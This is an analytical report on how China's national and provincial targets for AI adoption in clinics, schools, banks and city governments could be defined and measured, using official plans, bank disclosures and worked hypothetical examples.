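English versions of the hospital goal differ. Xinhua wrote that hospitals would "widely adopt" AI, while Youth.cn's *AI takes on rising role in healthcare* described a goal of making it available in most hospitals. "Most" could mean 51%, and a hospital can have a program available without using it. The Chinese verb, *kaizhan*, means to carry something out, so a hospital that bought a program but didn't use it shouldn't count. The clinic goal is looser because it refers to the coverage of "applications", the same ambiguous word (*yingyong*) as in the State Council's 90% target.

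Officials would also need to decide how much AI use counts as adoption. For primary-level doctors, the departments want software that suggests diagnoses, checks prescriptions, manages follow-up and supports traditional Chinese medicine. They don't explain whether a clinic needs all of these functions or only one. Most people wouldn't call checking prescriptions for errors AI-assisted diagnosis.

Hospitals have the same problem on a larger scale. The medical imaging entry in a 2024 National Health Commission reference list of AI uses covers X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound, skin photographs, heart traces and several other examinations. A hospital that uses AI only to find nodules on lung scans would have "carried out" AI imaging, even if doctors read everything else unaided. The departments seem aware of this, because their 2025 policy encourages hospitals to move from tools for a single disease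 to tools for several diseases of the same organ.

In the national health plan for 2026–2030, the health authorities set a more precise goal for health centres than for AI. They aim to keep the share of township and urban community health centres that meet a service standard above 95%. That goal specifies which institutions are counted, excluding village clinics, and that they must meet a standard. On AI, the authorities promise only, in the text of the same plan, to promote digital and intelligent technology "in an orderly way" in areas such as assisted diagnosis and health management.

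Provinces and regions are setting their own priorities. The national policy has its strongest wording for primary-level clinics, but the Xinjiang Health Commission's *自治区鼓励推动“人工智能+医疗卫生”建设应用发展实施方案（2026-2028年）*, a plan for the far-western region, sets a target of full coverage only for decision support in level-three hospitals. For clinics, its goal is "routine" use of AI in diagnosis and image reading. Putting large hospitals first is understandable, since they have better records and more technical staff, but it means Xinjiang could meet its own target for 2028 and still be far from the national one for 2030.

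### How a clinic can be covered but rarely use AI

Suppose a county has 200 clinics, each with 30 consultations a day, or 6,000 in total. The county buys AI diagnostic software and installs it in 190 of them. In 70 clinics, nobody opens it. Another 70 use it for one consultation a day, and the other 50 use it for ten. Doctors therefore use AI in 570 consultations a day. In 57 of these, the doctor changes a diagnosis or prescription after reading its suggestion.

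| What the county counts | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics with the software | 190 of 200 | 95% |
| Clinics that use it at least once a day | 120 of 200 | 60% |
| Consultations in which the doctor uses it | 570 of 6,000 | 9.5% |
| Consultations in which it changes the doctor's decision | 57 of 6,000 | About 1% |

The county could report "basically full coverage" based on the first line. The last line is closest to what patients would notice, but a higher number there isn't always better. If the software is often wrong, a good doctor should ignore it, and many patients with a cold don't need the software's second opinion. A sensible target for consultations would therefore be well below 100%.

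The third line also has a weakness, because some programs display a suggestion whenever a doctor types in symptoms. The supplier's records would then show AI use in nearly every consultation, even when the doctor never looked at the suggestion. Officials would have to count only the suggestions that doctors opened or responded to.

A similar gap between connection and use has already appeared in the sharing of test results between hospitals, which doesn't require AI. Yang and Li (2026) report in *国家卫健委:推进二级及以上医疗机构检查检验项目互认至少达300项* that all public hospitals at level two and above are connected to regional platforms for this purpose, but 8,069 of them, or 88.4%, have retrieved results from another institution through the system. Roughly 1,060 hospitals are therefore connected but have not used the system this way. The gap would probably be wider if a hospital had to share results every week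 to count as a user.

The health commission published both numbers for test results, and could do the same for AI. It also set a usable target for 2026, which is that hospitals at level two and above in the same prefecture should recognise one another's results for at least 300 kinds of test. An equivalent target for AI might be for 90% of clinics to use diagnostic software in at least one consultation in ten.

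Adoption is easier to measure in healthcare than in most industries, because many consultations leave an electronic record. The 2025 policy calls for a national system of health data platforms that connects every public and private institution. If clinic software recorded each time a doctor opened a suggestion, a province could calculate the rate without a survey. Xinjiang's plan could create another source of data. It encourages institutions to rent AI systems or buy them as a service, and suppliers who charge by use would have to keep records of that use.

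These records would still need checking, because rewards for adoption would give hospital departments a reason to open the software more often than their patients need. Xinjiang offers funding to "demonstration" institutions, and it gives priority to departments that do well in spreading AI when they apply for key specialty status.

### What clinics and hospitals report

The largest published numbers on clinics come from a supplier, iFlytek's medical company. It says its diagnostic assistant serves more than 77,000 primary-level institutions and has made over 1.1 billion suggestions, according to Securities Times, a Chinese financial newspaper. The company receives data from more than 1.7 million patient visits a day and uses it to train its models.

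China has roughly a million primary-level institutions, more than half of them village clinics, so iFlytek's system reaches about 8% of them. Other suppliers' systems would raise the national figure, but if every village clinic counts, China is far from "basically full coverage" unless those systems together reach many times as many institutions as iFlytek's. The share would be much higher if officials left out village clinics, as they did for the service standard in the national health plan.

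The daily figure averages about 22 visits per institution. The average for clinics must be lower, because the 1.7 million also includes visits to some of the more than 600 hospitals that use the company's products. The figure is respectable for a small clinic and suggests that many clinics run the system during ordinary work. However, it counts visits that send data to the company, so it doesn't show how many doctors read the suggestions or whether patients got a better diagnosis.

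Officials have made broader claims about pilot areas. In March 2026 the health commission presented results from five years of reform in 12 national and 186 provincial pilot zones for primary care. Science and Technology Daily reported from the press conference that AI-assisted diagnosis had become routine in primary care in the zones. The commission selected the 12 national zones to try out reforms, and some have spent heavily, so their results are weak evidence about ordinary rural counties. One county in Zhejiang invested over 3.5 billion yuan in its network of hospitals and clinics in five years.

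In hospitals, the clearest examples are of AI saving time. A doctor surnamed Hou at Beijing Chest Hospital told reporters that he used to need more than 20 minutes to go through all the images in one patient's lung scan. With an AI system that looks for nodules, his department now handles the scans of about 600 patients a day, Youth.cn reported. At 20 minutes each, 600 scans would take 200 hours, a full day's work for 25 doctors. If the department has fewer doctors than that, the saving must be large, unless staff used to check only some of the images closely or worked faster on simple cases. Hou's account doesn't include the number of staff, the time per scan with AI or the number of nodules missed.

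West China Hospital in Chengdu uses AI to contact patients after treatment. Yang and Lu report in *AI+医疗,前景可期更需厘清边界* that by 24 November 2025 the system covered 43 clinical departments and had followed up with patients 500,000 times. It had also made 793,000 automated phone calls. These numbers describe use far better than a count of hospitals with the software would. To calculate an adoption rate, the hospital would also have to report how many follow-ups were due in the same period. The 500,000 follow-ups would be most of the total if 600,000 were due, but only a tenth if five million were.

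All of this is good evidence that Chinese doctors use AI in real work, in some places on a large scale, but weak evidence that it improves care, because iFlytek and the hospitals report their own results and none of the figures has a comparison group. A county could produce better evidence at little extra cost by drawing lots to decide which clinics get the software first, then comparing missed diagnoses and unnecessary referrals at those clinics with those at clinics still waiting for it.

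### A doctor still has to decide

The word "assist" appears in all the main diagnostic goals of the 2025 health policy. The departments don't specify who is responsible if a doctor follows a wrong AI suggestion, but other rules limit what AI can do. Trial rules from 2022 on online consultations forbid software from taking the doctor's place and ban prescriptions that AI generates automatically. The doctor who sees the patient must write the prescription.

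A high adoption rate in clinics would therefore mean that many doctors consult AI, since AI can't legitimately treat patients alone. This restriction also limits how much time AI can save. A radiologist who has to check every scan can work faster with a program that marks suspicious spots, but can't leave the easy scans entirely to it.

China's national drug regulator registers AI products that count as medical devices and monitors them after they go on sale, while the National Health Commission supervises how hospitals and clinics use them, according to Chambers' legal guide *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025). The drug regulator could use its register to count the products on the market, but the health commission is better placed to find out whether hospitals and clinics use them.

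In the 2025 policy, the departments also want to grade AI applications by purpose, users and risk, test large models before and during use, and list forbidden uses of patients' data. Stricter rules for riskier applications would probably make adoption uneven. Appointment booking and follow-up calls could spread quickly, while tools that suggest cancer treatment would take longer. A combined rate for "AI in hospitals" would hide this difference, and hospitals could raise it most easily by adopting tools that matter little for diagnosis.

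### Teaching about AI and teaching with AI

Chinese education policy has two aims that are easy to confuse: teaching pupils what AI is and how to use it, and using AI to teach any subject. Suppose a school gives every pupil ten lessons on AI, but its teachers plan lessons and mark homework by hand. It has reached 100% on the first aim and zero on the second. A school that has no lessons on AI but uses AI software to mark all its homework has the opposite result.

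The first aim has the goal with the clearest date. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Education* (2024) sets a goal of making AI coursework "basically universal" in primary and secondary schools by 2030. Universal coursework would involve very different amounts of learning at different ages. The youngest pupils should just get some experience of AI, while high school students should ideally complete creative projects with advanced tools.

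The main policy for both aims is the *"AI + Education" Action Plan* from China's Ministry of Education and four other departments, dated 2 April 2026. Its general goals for 2030, none of which is a percentage, include a "pattern of deep integration" between AI and education, an AI education system for all stages of schooling, and useful applications that other schools can copy.

| Commitment in the 2026 plan | Aim | Out of what | Minimum standard |
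|---|---|---|---|
| Schools offer AI courses "fully" and "in sufficient quantity" | Teaching about AI | Primary and secondary schools | Class hours still to be decided |
| AI becomes a basic course at universities | Teaching about AI | Universities | Not stated |
| AI training reaches "full coverage" of teachers | Both | Teachers | Not stated |
| Learning companions, tutoring, lesson planning and marking with AI | Teaching with AI | Not stated | Not stated |
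| "A number of" useful applications by 2030 | Teaching with AI | None, since this is a count | Number not stated |

The plan makes education departments responsible for coordinating the work but doesn't name a body to report any of these results. It promises "full coverage" to only one particular group, teachers, for their training. At the press conference on the plan, a ministry official likewise emphasised a general AI literacy system for every stage of education and for all of society, according to China Daily's *China aims to build an AI literacy system* (2026).

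Courses are fairly easy to count because schools have timetables, but it is harder to decide the minimum amount of teaching that should qualify. The ministry wants local authorities to draw up curriculum guidelines and clarify the hours for each stage of schooling. If one province requires 20 hours a year and another accepts a single afternoon, both can report that all their schools teach AI. A national rate would be more informative if it were the share of pupils who had received a set minimum number of hours.

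Attendance at training is a similarly poor measure of teachers' skills. The plan encourages local authorities and schools to test teachers' abilities on a large scale and adjust the training to the results. They could then report how many teachers reached a certain standard, which would be a better measure than how many took a course.

### Counting AI in the classroom

AI in teaching is harder to measure because the plan covers many activities, and a school could adopt any one of them without the others. A teacher might use AI to prepare slides before class, pupils might do a simulated experiment during the lesson, and software could mark their work and answer questions afterwards. The departments also want AI to write exam papers, supervise exams and analyse how teachers behave in class.

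In a hypothetical school with 50 teachers and 1,000 pupils, all the teachers attend an AI training course, 20 use AI to plan lessons at least once a term, and five regularly use it in class with a total of 200 pupils. The school could report an adoption rate of 100% if it counts teachers trained, 40% if it counts teachers who plan lessons with AI, 10% if it counts teachers who regularly use it in class, or 20% if it counts pupils. Parents who read that a school has "adopted AI" probably think this refers to use by pupils.

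The government is building systems that could supply the data. Under the plan, the ministry will select the best AI agents for education and put them on its national online platforms, where it could count the teachers and pupils who use them. The plan also includes digital records for students and routine, data-based supervision of how schools use AI. A count from the platforms would miss schools that buy commercial products. It would also miss teachers who use an ordinary chatbot to write worksheets, which may be one of the most common uses.

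Students also use AI outside these systems. CNNIC's survey implies that about 181 million students, including university students, used generative AI at least once in the second half of 2025. The figures don't separate schoolwork from entertainment, or use assigned by teachers from use students chose themselves. But they make it fairly clear that many students already use AI, whatever their schools have adopted.

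Official sources suggest that AI education in schools is still spreading from selected places. In January 2026, the Shandong Institute of Education Sciences described a new national alliance for AI education in primary and secondary schools, with a network across seven regions, and said local projects had provided useful experience for moving "from pilot to popularisation". The institute advises on provincial education policy and is broadly enthusiastic about AI, so it had no obvious reason to understate progress.

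The ministry also seems unsure how AI affects learning. Its plan calls for continuing "social experiments" with AI and for a scientific assessment of how technology affects education. To be useful, such a trial would have to end by testing pupils without AI. If a pupil with a good AI tutor hands in better homework, the marks alone can't show whether the pupil has understood the subject or the tutor did most of the work.

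### Limits on pupils' use

The 2026 plan asks schools to control which AI products come onto campus and promises rules for using devices. Under the plan, regulators should review large models for education before schools use them, so that the content is "positive, healthy, and oriented toward social good". The problems the departments want to prevent include cheating, leaks of private information and fiercer competition over exams. Fiercer competition may be hard to avoid, since the same plan promotes AI for setting and marking exams, and ambitious parents will presumably want any tutor that raises scores.

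Younger children face tighter limits. A 2025 guide from a Ministry of Education advisory committee says primary pupils should not use open-ended generative AI on their own. Teachers can still show a class what a chatbot produces, so a primary school can teach about AI and use it in lessons even if few pupils use a chatbot themselves.

A single adoption rate for pupils would be a bad target, because a high rate of independent chatbot use in a primary school would be a sign that the school was ignoring the guide. The ministry could instead measure teachers' use in primary schools and supervised use by pupils in secondary schools, and publish the two separately. If officials applied the State Council's 90% goal to everyone in China, they would have to decide whether a primary pupil who watches a teacher use AI counts as a user.

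## How would adoption in finance and city management be measured?

AI adoption should be easier to measure in finance than in city management. Every bank needs a licence, nearly every transaction leaves a record, and since June 2026 the financial regulator has required banks and insurers to report some of their uses of AI. A city government may use AI for jobs as different as timing traffic lights and checking permit applications, so a single rate for all of them would mean little. The AI Plus Opinions and the AI chapters of the Outline set no percentage for either field.

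### National goals for finance

The Outline repeats the State Council's call for terminals and agents to spread through finance, and its chapter 12 promises high-quality datasets for finance and other key sectors (EUCLERA's translation). Banks can train models on such datasets, but counting the datasets would measure supply, not use. Counting terminals and agents would come closer to measuring use. In a bank, a terminal might be a machine in a branch that answers spoken questions, and an agent might collect the documents for a loan file.

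Two authorities turn these aims into policy. The National Financial Regulatory Administration (NFRA) supervises banks and insurers, while the People's Bank of China, the central bank, oversees payments. Their published goals are vaguer than the 90% rate, and at least one would be easy to meet. The main five-year goal in the NFRA's digital finance plan of December 2025 is "positive progress" in digital transformation, according to Zhitongcaijing's *China Financial Supervision and Administration*, a newswire report.

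The central bank has been just as cautious. *China's AI objectives for finance outlined at Beijing conference* (Jiang, 2025) reports that Li Wei, the head of the bank's technology department, announced in December 2025 that the bank would write a new financial technology plan centred on AI and policies for "prudent" use. A year later the bank's governor, Pan Gongsheng, promised to "steadily promote" AI in finance, including in the bank's own analysis of monetary policy and financial risks, but *China's central bank to strengthen financing support for AI companies* (Xinhua, 2026) gives no numerical goal. *China's Central Bank to Overhaul Monetary Policy, Financial Regulation in Five-Year Plan* (Du, 2026) lists priorities from the bank's programme for 2026–2030, and AI is not among them.

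One local policy, Shenzhen's plan for digital finance, does set a numerical target. The plan, which the central bank's Shenzhen branch published in April 2025, aims for nine new officially supervised trials of financial technology by 2027, bringing the total to 22. Some of these trials may not involve AI, and the total would not measure how many of the city's banks use it.

### What the banks disclose

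Large banks mostly report their number of "scenarios", or separate uses of AI. Economic Daily's *银行拓展人工智能应用场景* reports several figures that Zhao Guide, a vice president of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), gave when the bank presented its results for the first half of 2026. The Asian Banker, a trade publication, has a figure for Bank of China, and Jiang (2026), in *Lenders bank on smart tech for upgrade*, has one for a smaller bank.

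| Bank | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ICBC | More than 600 large-model scenarios | Number of uses |
| ICBC | Over 1 trillion yuan of credit reviewed with an AI assistant in the first half of 2026 | Money |
| ICBC | Data entry 25 times faster than by hand | Speed of one task |
| Bank of China | 274 internal AI scenarios by mid-2025 | Number of uses |
| Jiangsu Su Merchants Bank | More than 90 AI applications | Number of uses |

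ICBC reports more than twice as many AI scenarios as Bank of China, but the counts aren't directly comparable. They are about a year apart, ICBC's covers only large models, and Bank of China's covers only internal uses. The banks may also divide their work differently. One might count "customer service" as a single scenario, while another counts lost cards, exchange rates and branch opening hours separately.

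An international comparison shows how much the definition of an AI use case can vary. The Asian Banker cites research by Evident Insights, which found that 47 of the world's 50 largest banks announced 173 new AI use cases in a year, an average of fewer than four each. ICBC's total is cumulative and includes uses it never announced individually, but it probably also counts much smaller uses. The NDRC's planned guide to classifying AI scenarios could make such counts more consistent if banks adopted it.

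ICBC's credit figure is more informative, because it measures work the bank has done with AI. To turn it into a rate, ICBC would have to publish the total amount of credit it reviewed in the same six months. If that was 5 trillion yuan, AI assisted with at least a fifth of it. A rate based on money would still show little about ordinary borrowers, since one loan of a billion yuan to a power company counts as much as 10,000 loans of 100,000 yuan to shopkeepers. The bank could fix this by also publishing the share of loan applications it reviewed with AI's help.

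The third ICBC figure measures a result, but only for one step in a longer process. Suppose a loan takes five hours of staff time, including 25 minutes of data entry. If AI does the data entry in one minute, the bank saves 24 minutes, or 8% of the total. Customers would notice little difference unless the other steps also became faster.

Surveys could cover more institutions. For *AI助推金融服务业焕新升级* (2026), the consultancy PwC collected 201 responses from banks, insurers and asset managers in mainland China and Hong Kong between October 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that AI had moved from pilots to large-scale use, although firms still struggled with poor data and a shortage of skilled staff. The survey is reasonable evidence of the direction of change but a weaker basis for a national rate, because it includes Hong Kong and 201 firms are a small part of the industry.

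People in the industry are less confident about agents, the part of finance closest to the State Council's 90% target. According to a July 2026 article on twt企业IT社区, a website for corporate IT staff, banking still lacked impressive examples of large-scale agent use, despite managers' high hopes. A month later Lü Zhongtao, writing for the China Finance 40 Forum, a think tank, described the industry's shared task as moving financial AI from "usable" to good, regularly used and trustworthy. Counting scenarios can't measure that change, because a tool that staff use every hour counts the same as one they tried once.

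### Rules for lending and advice

The NFRA's main AI policy for banks and insurers, a set of Guiding Opinions issued on 18 June 2026, has 32 measures but no adoption target. The regulator wants institutions to use only as much AI as their risk management can handle, so a bank with weak controls would follow the policy by adopting less.

The strictest rules are for "high-risk" uses of generative AI. These include moving money, valuing assets, approving credit, deciding whether to insure someone, paying claims and managing risk. A use is also high-risk if it directly concerns customers' interests and affects whether they sign a financial contract. Before using AI in any of these ways, an institution needs approval from its own risk management committee. It also has to monitor the system, decide in advance when to switch it off, and have a backup system or staff ready to take over.

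In high-risk work, AI whose output can't be adequately explained may only assist, and a person must make the final decision. This probably covers most large language models, since even their developers can rarely trace why a model gave a particular answer. ICBC's credit assistant complies as long as loan officers still decide. A separate rule requires human review whenever any AI model, generative or not, contributes to a key decision about customers' rights or one with a substantial financial effect. The bank must keep the original data and a record of the model's reasoning.

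Investment advice has no section of its own, but the general rules cover much of it. A chatbot that recommends a savings product and helps the customer buy it would almost certainly be high-risk, while one that only explains what a bond is might not be. In both cases the bank must clearly label AI-generated content and tell customers about it.

These rules leave limited room for agents that decide and act on their own. Even so, Economic Daily reported that the national internet regulator and two other departments called in May 2026 for agents to help with credit approval, fraud detection and money laundering checks. An agent can block a suspicious card payment within seconds and let staff review the case later, but a person would usually need to decide before an agent could turn down a mortgage. Banks could therefore reach a high adoption rate for agents in fraud detection long before they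 did in lending.

Sheila Bair, a former US bank regulator who sits on the NFRA's international advisory council, wants institutions to go slowly until regulators understand the risks better. One of her concerns is biased credit decisions, according to China Daily's *Finance sector AI oversight encouraged* (2026). The banks' figures above would not reveal this bias, because a biased model could review a trillion yuan of credit as quickly as a fair one. A bank could check for it by comparing how often equally creditworthy people from different groups get loans with and without the AI's advice.

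### A register for banks and a count of payments

The NFRA may already be collecting the data it needs to calculate an adoption rate. Each bank or insurer that uses AI must keep a list of its applications, graded by risk, and must report to the NFRA or a local office if it uses generative AI in services to the public or in high-risk work. The NFRA could divide the number of institutions that report such uses by the total number it supervises.

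This would give a fairly reliable adoption rate for generative AI that affects customers. It would miss banks whose staff use chatbots only to draft internal memos and banks that rely on older, non-generative models to score borrowers, since they wouldn't have to report those uses. The internal lists should include both uses, but the NFRA would have to collect the lists first, and it hasn't promised to publish anything from the lists or the reports. The Beijing statistics bureau's survey of banks and insurers would allow a rough check in that city.

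The NFRA would also need enough staff to check the reports. A World Bank survey of 27 financial authorities in emerging and developing economies found that only three (11%) used AI in their core supervisory work. Nearly half lacked adequate means to monitor AI and assess its effects. China Daily, which reported the survey, doesn't mention whether China took part, so the findings may not apply to China.

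Payment records might be the best way to measure the use of agents. To reduce risk and keep the market from fragmenting, the central bank urged the industry in August 2026 to agree on common rules and standards for agents that pay on a user's behalf, according to Caixin's *AI Agent Payment Risks Catch PBOC’s Eye* (2026). If the standards required a marker on every payment that an agent starts, payment companies could calculate the share of payments that agents start from their own records, much as phone companies count 5G users. They could also count how many people used an agent to pay at least once in a given month.

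The two rates could differ widely. If 100 people made 30 payments each in a month, and 60 of them each let an agent handle one, 60% of people would have used an agent, but agents would have handled only 2% of payments (60 of 3,000).

### Small banks

The measured rate of AI adoption in Chinese banking would depend heavily on whether it is calculated by number of banks or by assets. China has several thousand banks, most of them small rural ones, and the six largest state-owned banks hold roughly two-fifths of the sector's assets. If only those six used AI, adoption would be well under 1% by number of banks but about 40% by assets.

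Shang Fulin, a former top regulator of both banking and securities, warned in December 2025 that a digital divide could leave smaller institutions behind. Jiangsu Su Merchants Bank's 90 applications show that a bank doesn't have to be huge to use a lot of AI. But it is a digital bank, so it is weak evidence of what a rural lender with a few branches and an old computer system could do.

The authorities mainly want small banks to use what larger ones have built. The NFRA encourages large institutions to supply computing power, technology and management experience to smaller ones, and encourages small banks to develop applications together. The central bank's technology department plans a pilot base for finance to make it cheaper to train models and try out applications.

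Some of the risk rules, however, discourage banks from using outside models. A generative model from an outside supplier must already have completed filing with the internet regulator, and the bank must then assess it too. The Asian Banker expects these requirements to push banks toward developing their own models, which ICBC can afford but a rural bank usually can't. The NFRA also warns against relying too heavily on a few suppliers, which may be hard to avoid if hundreds of small banks rent their AI from the same large one.

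If such sharing works, the number of banks with AI could rise very quickly. A provincial group of rural banks could switch on one shared assistant for 80 members on the same day. Their staff might still not use it, just as a clinic can have diagnostic software that no doctor opens.

### What city management covers

The State Council's plans for cities go beyond traffic. Its AI Plus Opinions call for smarter municipal infrastructure and for cities to plan and build with intelligent terminals in mind. This could include roads that exchange data with vehicles, since the State Council lists connected cars as terminals. The Opinions also call for AI in safety inspections, disaster prevention, rescue work, environmental monitoring and public tenders. For government services, the State Council hopes for systems that recognise what people need, arrange the service in advance and handle the paperwork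 from start to finish.

The Outline has a similar list and emphasizes early warning, command and real-time response. Neither document explains how to judge a city's progress, even toward the State Council's 2027 goal of a larger role for AI in public governance.

A city could measure each kind of work in at least three ways. The measures below are illustrations, not official indicators:

| Work | Systems in place | Tasks handled | Results |
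|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Junctions with AI-controlled lights | Vehicles that pass through them | Journey times |
| Planning | Departments with planning software | Plans that staff test with it | Mostly visible only years later |
| Inspection | Sites with AI cameras or sensors | Hazards that inspectors confirm | Accidents |
| Emergency warning | Rivers and slopes under watch | Warnings issued | Hours of notice, missed events, false alarms |
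| Online services | Offices with an AI assistant | Applications completed with it | Days until a decision, errors |

Traffic is the simplest case. If a city uses AI to control the lights at 300 of its 1,000 junctions, adoption is 30% by junctions, but 70% by vehicles if those junctions carry 70% of the traffic. Neither figure measures whether AI shortens journeys. Journey times also depend on things like new metro lines and school holidays, so the city could isolate the effect of AI by running the lights with and without it in alternate weeks and comparing journey times.

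Warnings are harder to judge. A city that uses AI to watch 200 unstable slopes may go several years without a landslide, and would then have no results to report even if the system was excellent. More warnings aren't always better, since residents who have left their homes for three false alarms may ignore the next warning. Cities would need to pool their data over several years to find out how many disasters the systems warned of and how many they missed.

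Response time is a popular measure of public services, but AI can make it misleading. Suppose a resident reports a broken street light. A clerk used to reply after four hours, and the repair took three days. Now a chatbot replies in two seconds, but the repair still takes three days. Time to repair would be the better measure, because the city's average response time falls even though repairs are no faster.

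The State Council's idea of arranging services in advance makes adoption harder to measure, because successful AI would reduce the number of applications. If a city finds families who qualify for a childcare subsidy and pays them automatically, they never apply, so a rate based on applications would leave them out. The city would do better to estimate how many families qualify and count how many of them receive the money.

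### Large models in government offices

In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the NDRC issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, which apply to government work. The agencies described them as guidance and a basic reference, with the stated purpose of making deployment safe, steady and orderly. The State Council had used almost the same words two months earlier, and the planners used them again in the Outline. This wording is much more cautious than the health authorities' aim of reaching nearly every primary-level clinic.

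The caution is understandable because a resident may miss a payment if a large model's answer includes a made-up pension rule, and the answer would appear to be official. An office that uses a model only to search its own files runs less risk. A rate for "government offices with a large model" would count both kinds of office the same way. Counting internal and public-facing uses separately, as the NFRA's reporting rule already does for banks, would be more useful.

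Shared systems create another counting problem. Suppose a province's 100 counties could either each buy their own model or all use a single model that the province runs. Counting systems would show 100 times as much adoption if they bought their own, even though every county would have access to a model either way. Sharing one model is probably cheaper and easier to keep secure, so a target for the number of systems would reward the worse choice.

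The planners seem to prefer that government bodies share systems and data. The Outline calls for a better nationwide platform for online services, common infrastructure for government applications, and more data exchange between departments, levels of government and regions. This should reduce duplication if local governments use the common systems instead of adding their own.

### AI for show

Chinese officials use the term "digital formalism" for technology that mainly serves to impress superiors. In 2026, the NFRA's Shanghai office issued measures on AI to local banks and insurers. According to Economic Daily, the office told them to control which high-risk uses they allow, partly to prevent misuse and digital formalism. In the same measures, it encouraged them to use more AI in marketing, lending, insurance claims and risk control. The regulator considers digital formalism real enough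 to mention, but the warning doesn't show how common it is.

Counting scenarios makes this kind of display easy. A bank or city department can split one chatbot into ten scenarios, or launch a tool for a press conference and then stop using it. Chongqing also counts scenarios, and its figure for 2025 changed sharply between two versions of its AI plan. Requiring a minimum level of use would reduce the temptation. For example, a scenario could count only if staff or residents had used it on most working days in the past three months.

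The NFRA has begun to address the problem in its national policy. It wants banks to weigh the cost of AI against the benefits, explore ways of judging each application by its value to the business, and manage applications through to "evaluation and exit". A bank that followed this policy would close the tools nobody uses. If ICBC dropped 100 of its 600 scenarios because nobody used them, its best-known AI figure would fall by a sixth, even though its staff and customers would use AI as much as before.

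## How does the government push adoption, and what limits does it set?

The Chinese government promotes AI mainly by making it cheaper and less risky for firms to try, and pressing the organisations it owns to use it. Neither the AI Plus Opinions nor the Outline requires private companies to use AI. The limits apply mostly to AI services offered to the public, so a factory that uses AI only for its own work faces few of them.

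### From the State Council to a district office

The State Council put the NDRC in charge of coordinating the AI Plus initiative and told every region and department to adapt it to local conditions. Ministries write policies for their own sectors. According to Xinhua, these now cover transport and resource recycling as well as manufacturing, healthcare, education and finance.

Provinces write their own versions of the Opinions. Chongqing released its version, an action plan, less than four months after the original. The city government's (重庆市人民政府) later five-year AI plan includes the 90% adoption goal and a list of showcase sites to build: 50 "future factories", 50 schools, 30 hospitals, 20 markets, 15 nursing homes, 10 rehabilitation centres and five farms.

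That makes 180 sites in a municipality of about 32 million people. A district official can choose a school, find the money for a showcase site there and open the site on time, but can't make residents buy AI phones. Local officials will therefore probably put most of their effort into the showcase sites, which would have little direct effect on the adoption rate.

Officials' careers depend partly on how well they carry out plans. Under chapters 61 and 62 of the Outline (EUCLERA's translation), regions and departments must draw up "assessable" measures and report their progress to the Party leadership. Because the Outline does not include an AI adoption rate, the 90% goal can count in an official's appraisal only through a lower-level plan, such as Chongqing's, or through a superior's judgement. Chongqing promises a mid-term and a final evaluation of its AI plan, but reserves the right to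 adjust the tasks.

### Centrally owned enterprises

The government has more direct influence over the roughly 100 centrally owned enterprises, such as oil companies and power grid operators. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) supervises these enterprises and runs an "AI+" special action for them. In February 2026 its chairman, Zhang Yuzhuo, told them to "raise their political stance" and act as key providers of computing power, according to China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026). SASAC also wanted them to develop AI applications that fit their main business and are reliable enough for large-scale use.

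In July SASAC told the heads of these enterprises to write and carry out their own five-year plans and to create more "strategic, high-value" scenarios and datasets, according to the technology news site TMTPost. Later that month it published a second batch of scenarios and datasets, the financial news service Yicai reported. According to Beijing News, SASAC's planning chief, Dai Xi, told reporters that it had a list of 100 benchmark scenarios by September.

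A hundred scenarios is about one per enterprise, so the list gives examples of use rather than measuring it. ICBC, a state-owned bank outside SASAC's programme, counts more than 600 scenarios of its own.

The programme may matter more to the enterprises' suppliers. SASAC wants the enterprises to open their scenarios to companies in their supply chains and develop solutions with them. A small software company could then test its inspection program on real power lines, which it could hardly do otherwise.

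Managers of state enterprises also have reasons to adopt AI that private owners lack. In chapter 18 of the Outline, the government promises to evaluate how well state enterprises fulfil their "strategic missions". A manager might therefore approve an AI project with a poor financial return, so adoption by a state enterprise is weaker evidence that AI is profitable than adoption by a private firm spending its own money.

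### What the policy tools change for a firm

Suppose a private company with 200 employees makes metal castings and is considering an AI system to check them for cracks. The project would cost 1 million yuan: 400,000 for cameras and installation, 300,000 for adapting a model to the company's castings, 200,000 for staff time and 100,000 for computing. The owner isn't sure the system will work.

A pilot base could reduce that uncertainty. Xinhua reports that China has more than 30 national pilot bases, which give developers access to real working conditions. Liu Zhenzhong, a researcher at an NDRC institute, expects the bases to greatly reduce what firms spend on trial and error, according to *中共中央、国务院：部署19项重点举措，全面实施“人工智能+”行动* on the financial news site 华尔街见闻. The castings company could see how the system performed on similar parts before paying for it.

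This depends on whether there is a base for the right industry. Chongqing's national base is for human resources services, and companies can use it to develop models for tasks such as matching people to jobs. The city is planning others for fields such as inland shipping and health insurance, but none of these would help with cracked castings.

Subsidised computing would make less difference to this company. Chongqing gives out vouchers for rented computing power and is considering "token vouchers", which would pay for the use of language models according to how much text they process. A voucher for half of the company's computing would save it 50,000 yuan, or 5% of the project's cost. A voucher covering the same share would save far more for a firm that trains its own large model, because computing can be its largest expense.

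Chongqing also wants to collect statistics on token use, which measures how much text language models process for the city's users. The statistics could show whether use is growing, but not how many firms use AI, since one large company might account for most of the total.

Public datasets could reduce the 300,000 yuan cost of adapting the model. Chongqing aims to have 5,000 high-quality datasets by 2030, up from 85 in 2025, on subjects ranging from battery safety to financial fraud. The castings company could start from a good collection of crack images, though it would still need pictures of its own products. Firms have little reason to share such pictures with competitors, which is presumably why the State Council wants to explore paying contributors according to the value of their data.

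Technical standards make it easier to compare and switch suppliers. Chongqing, for example, encourages companies to agree on common interfaces for AI agents. Without a common interface, a manufacturer's purchasing agent might be unable to communicate with its supplier's sales agent, and the manufacturer would then have to pay for a custom connection or go back to email.

Government procurement mainly helps the companies that sell AI. Chapter 10 of the Outline promises that the government will buy more "independently innovated" products. Public orders could give the seller of the crack detector a track record and perhaps lower the detector's price, but the castings company gets no money from them.

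State investment funds also go mostly to developers. The State Council calls for more "patient capital", meaning money that investors can leave in a company for many years. Chongqing wants banks to accept algorithms and data rights as security for loans, which is useful for an AI start-up that owns little else. The castings company already has machines to offer as security, so it would gain more from the funding and tax relief for factory upgrades that the central leadership promised in October 2026.

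In the same document, the leadership encouraged universities to license technology to smaller firms on a "use first, pay later" basis. This could influence the owner more than a small discount would, because the company could see whether the system works before paying the licence fee. It would still have to pay for the cameras and staff time upfront.

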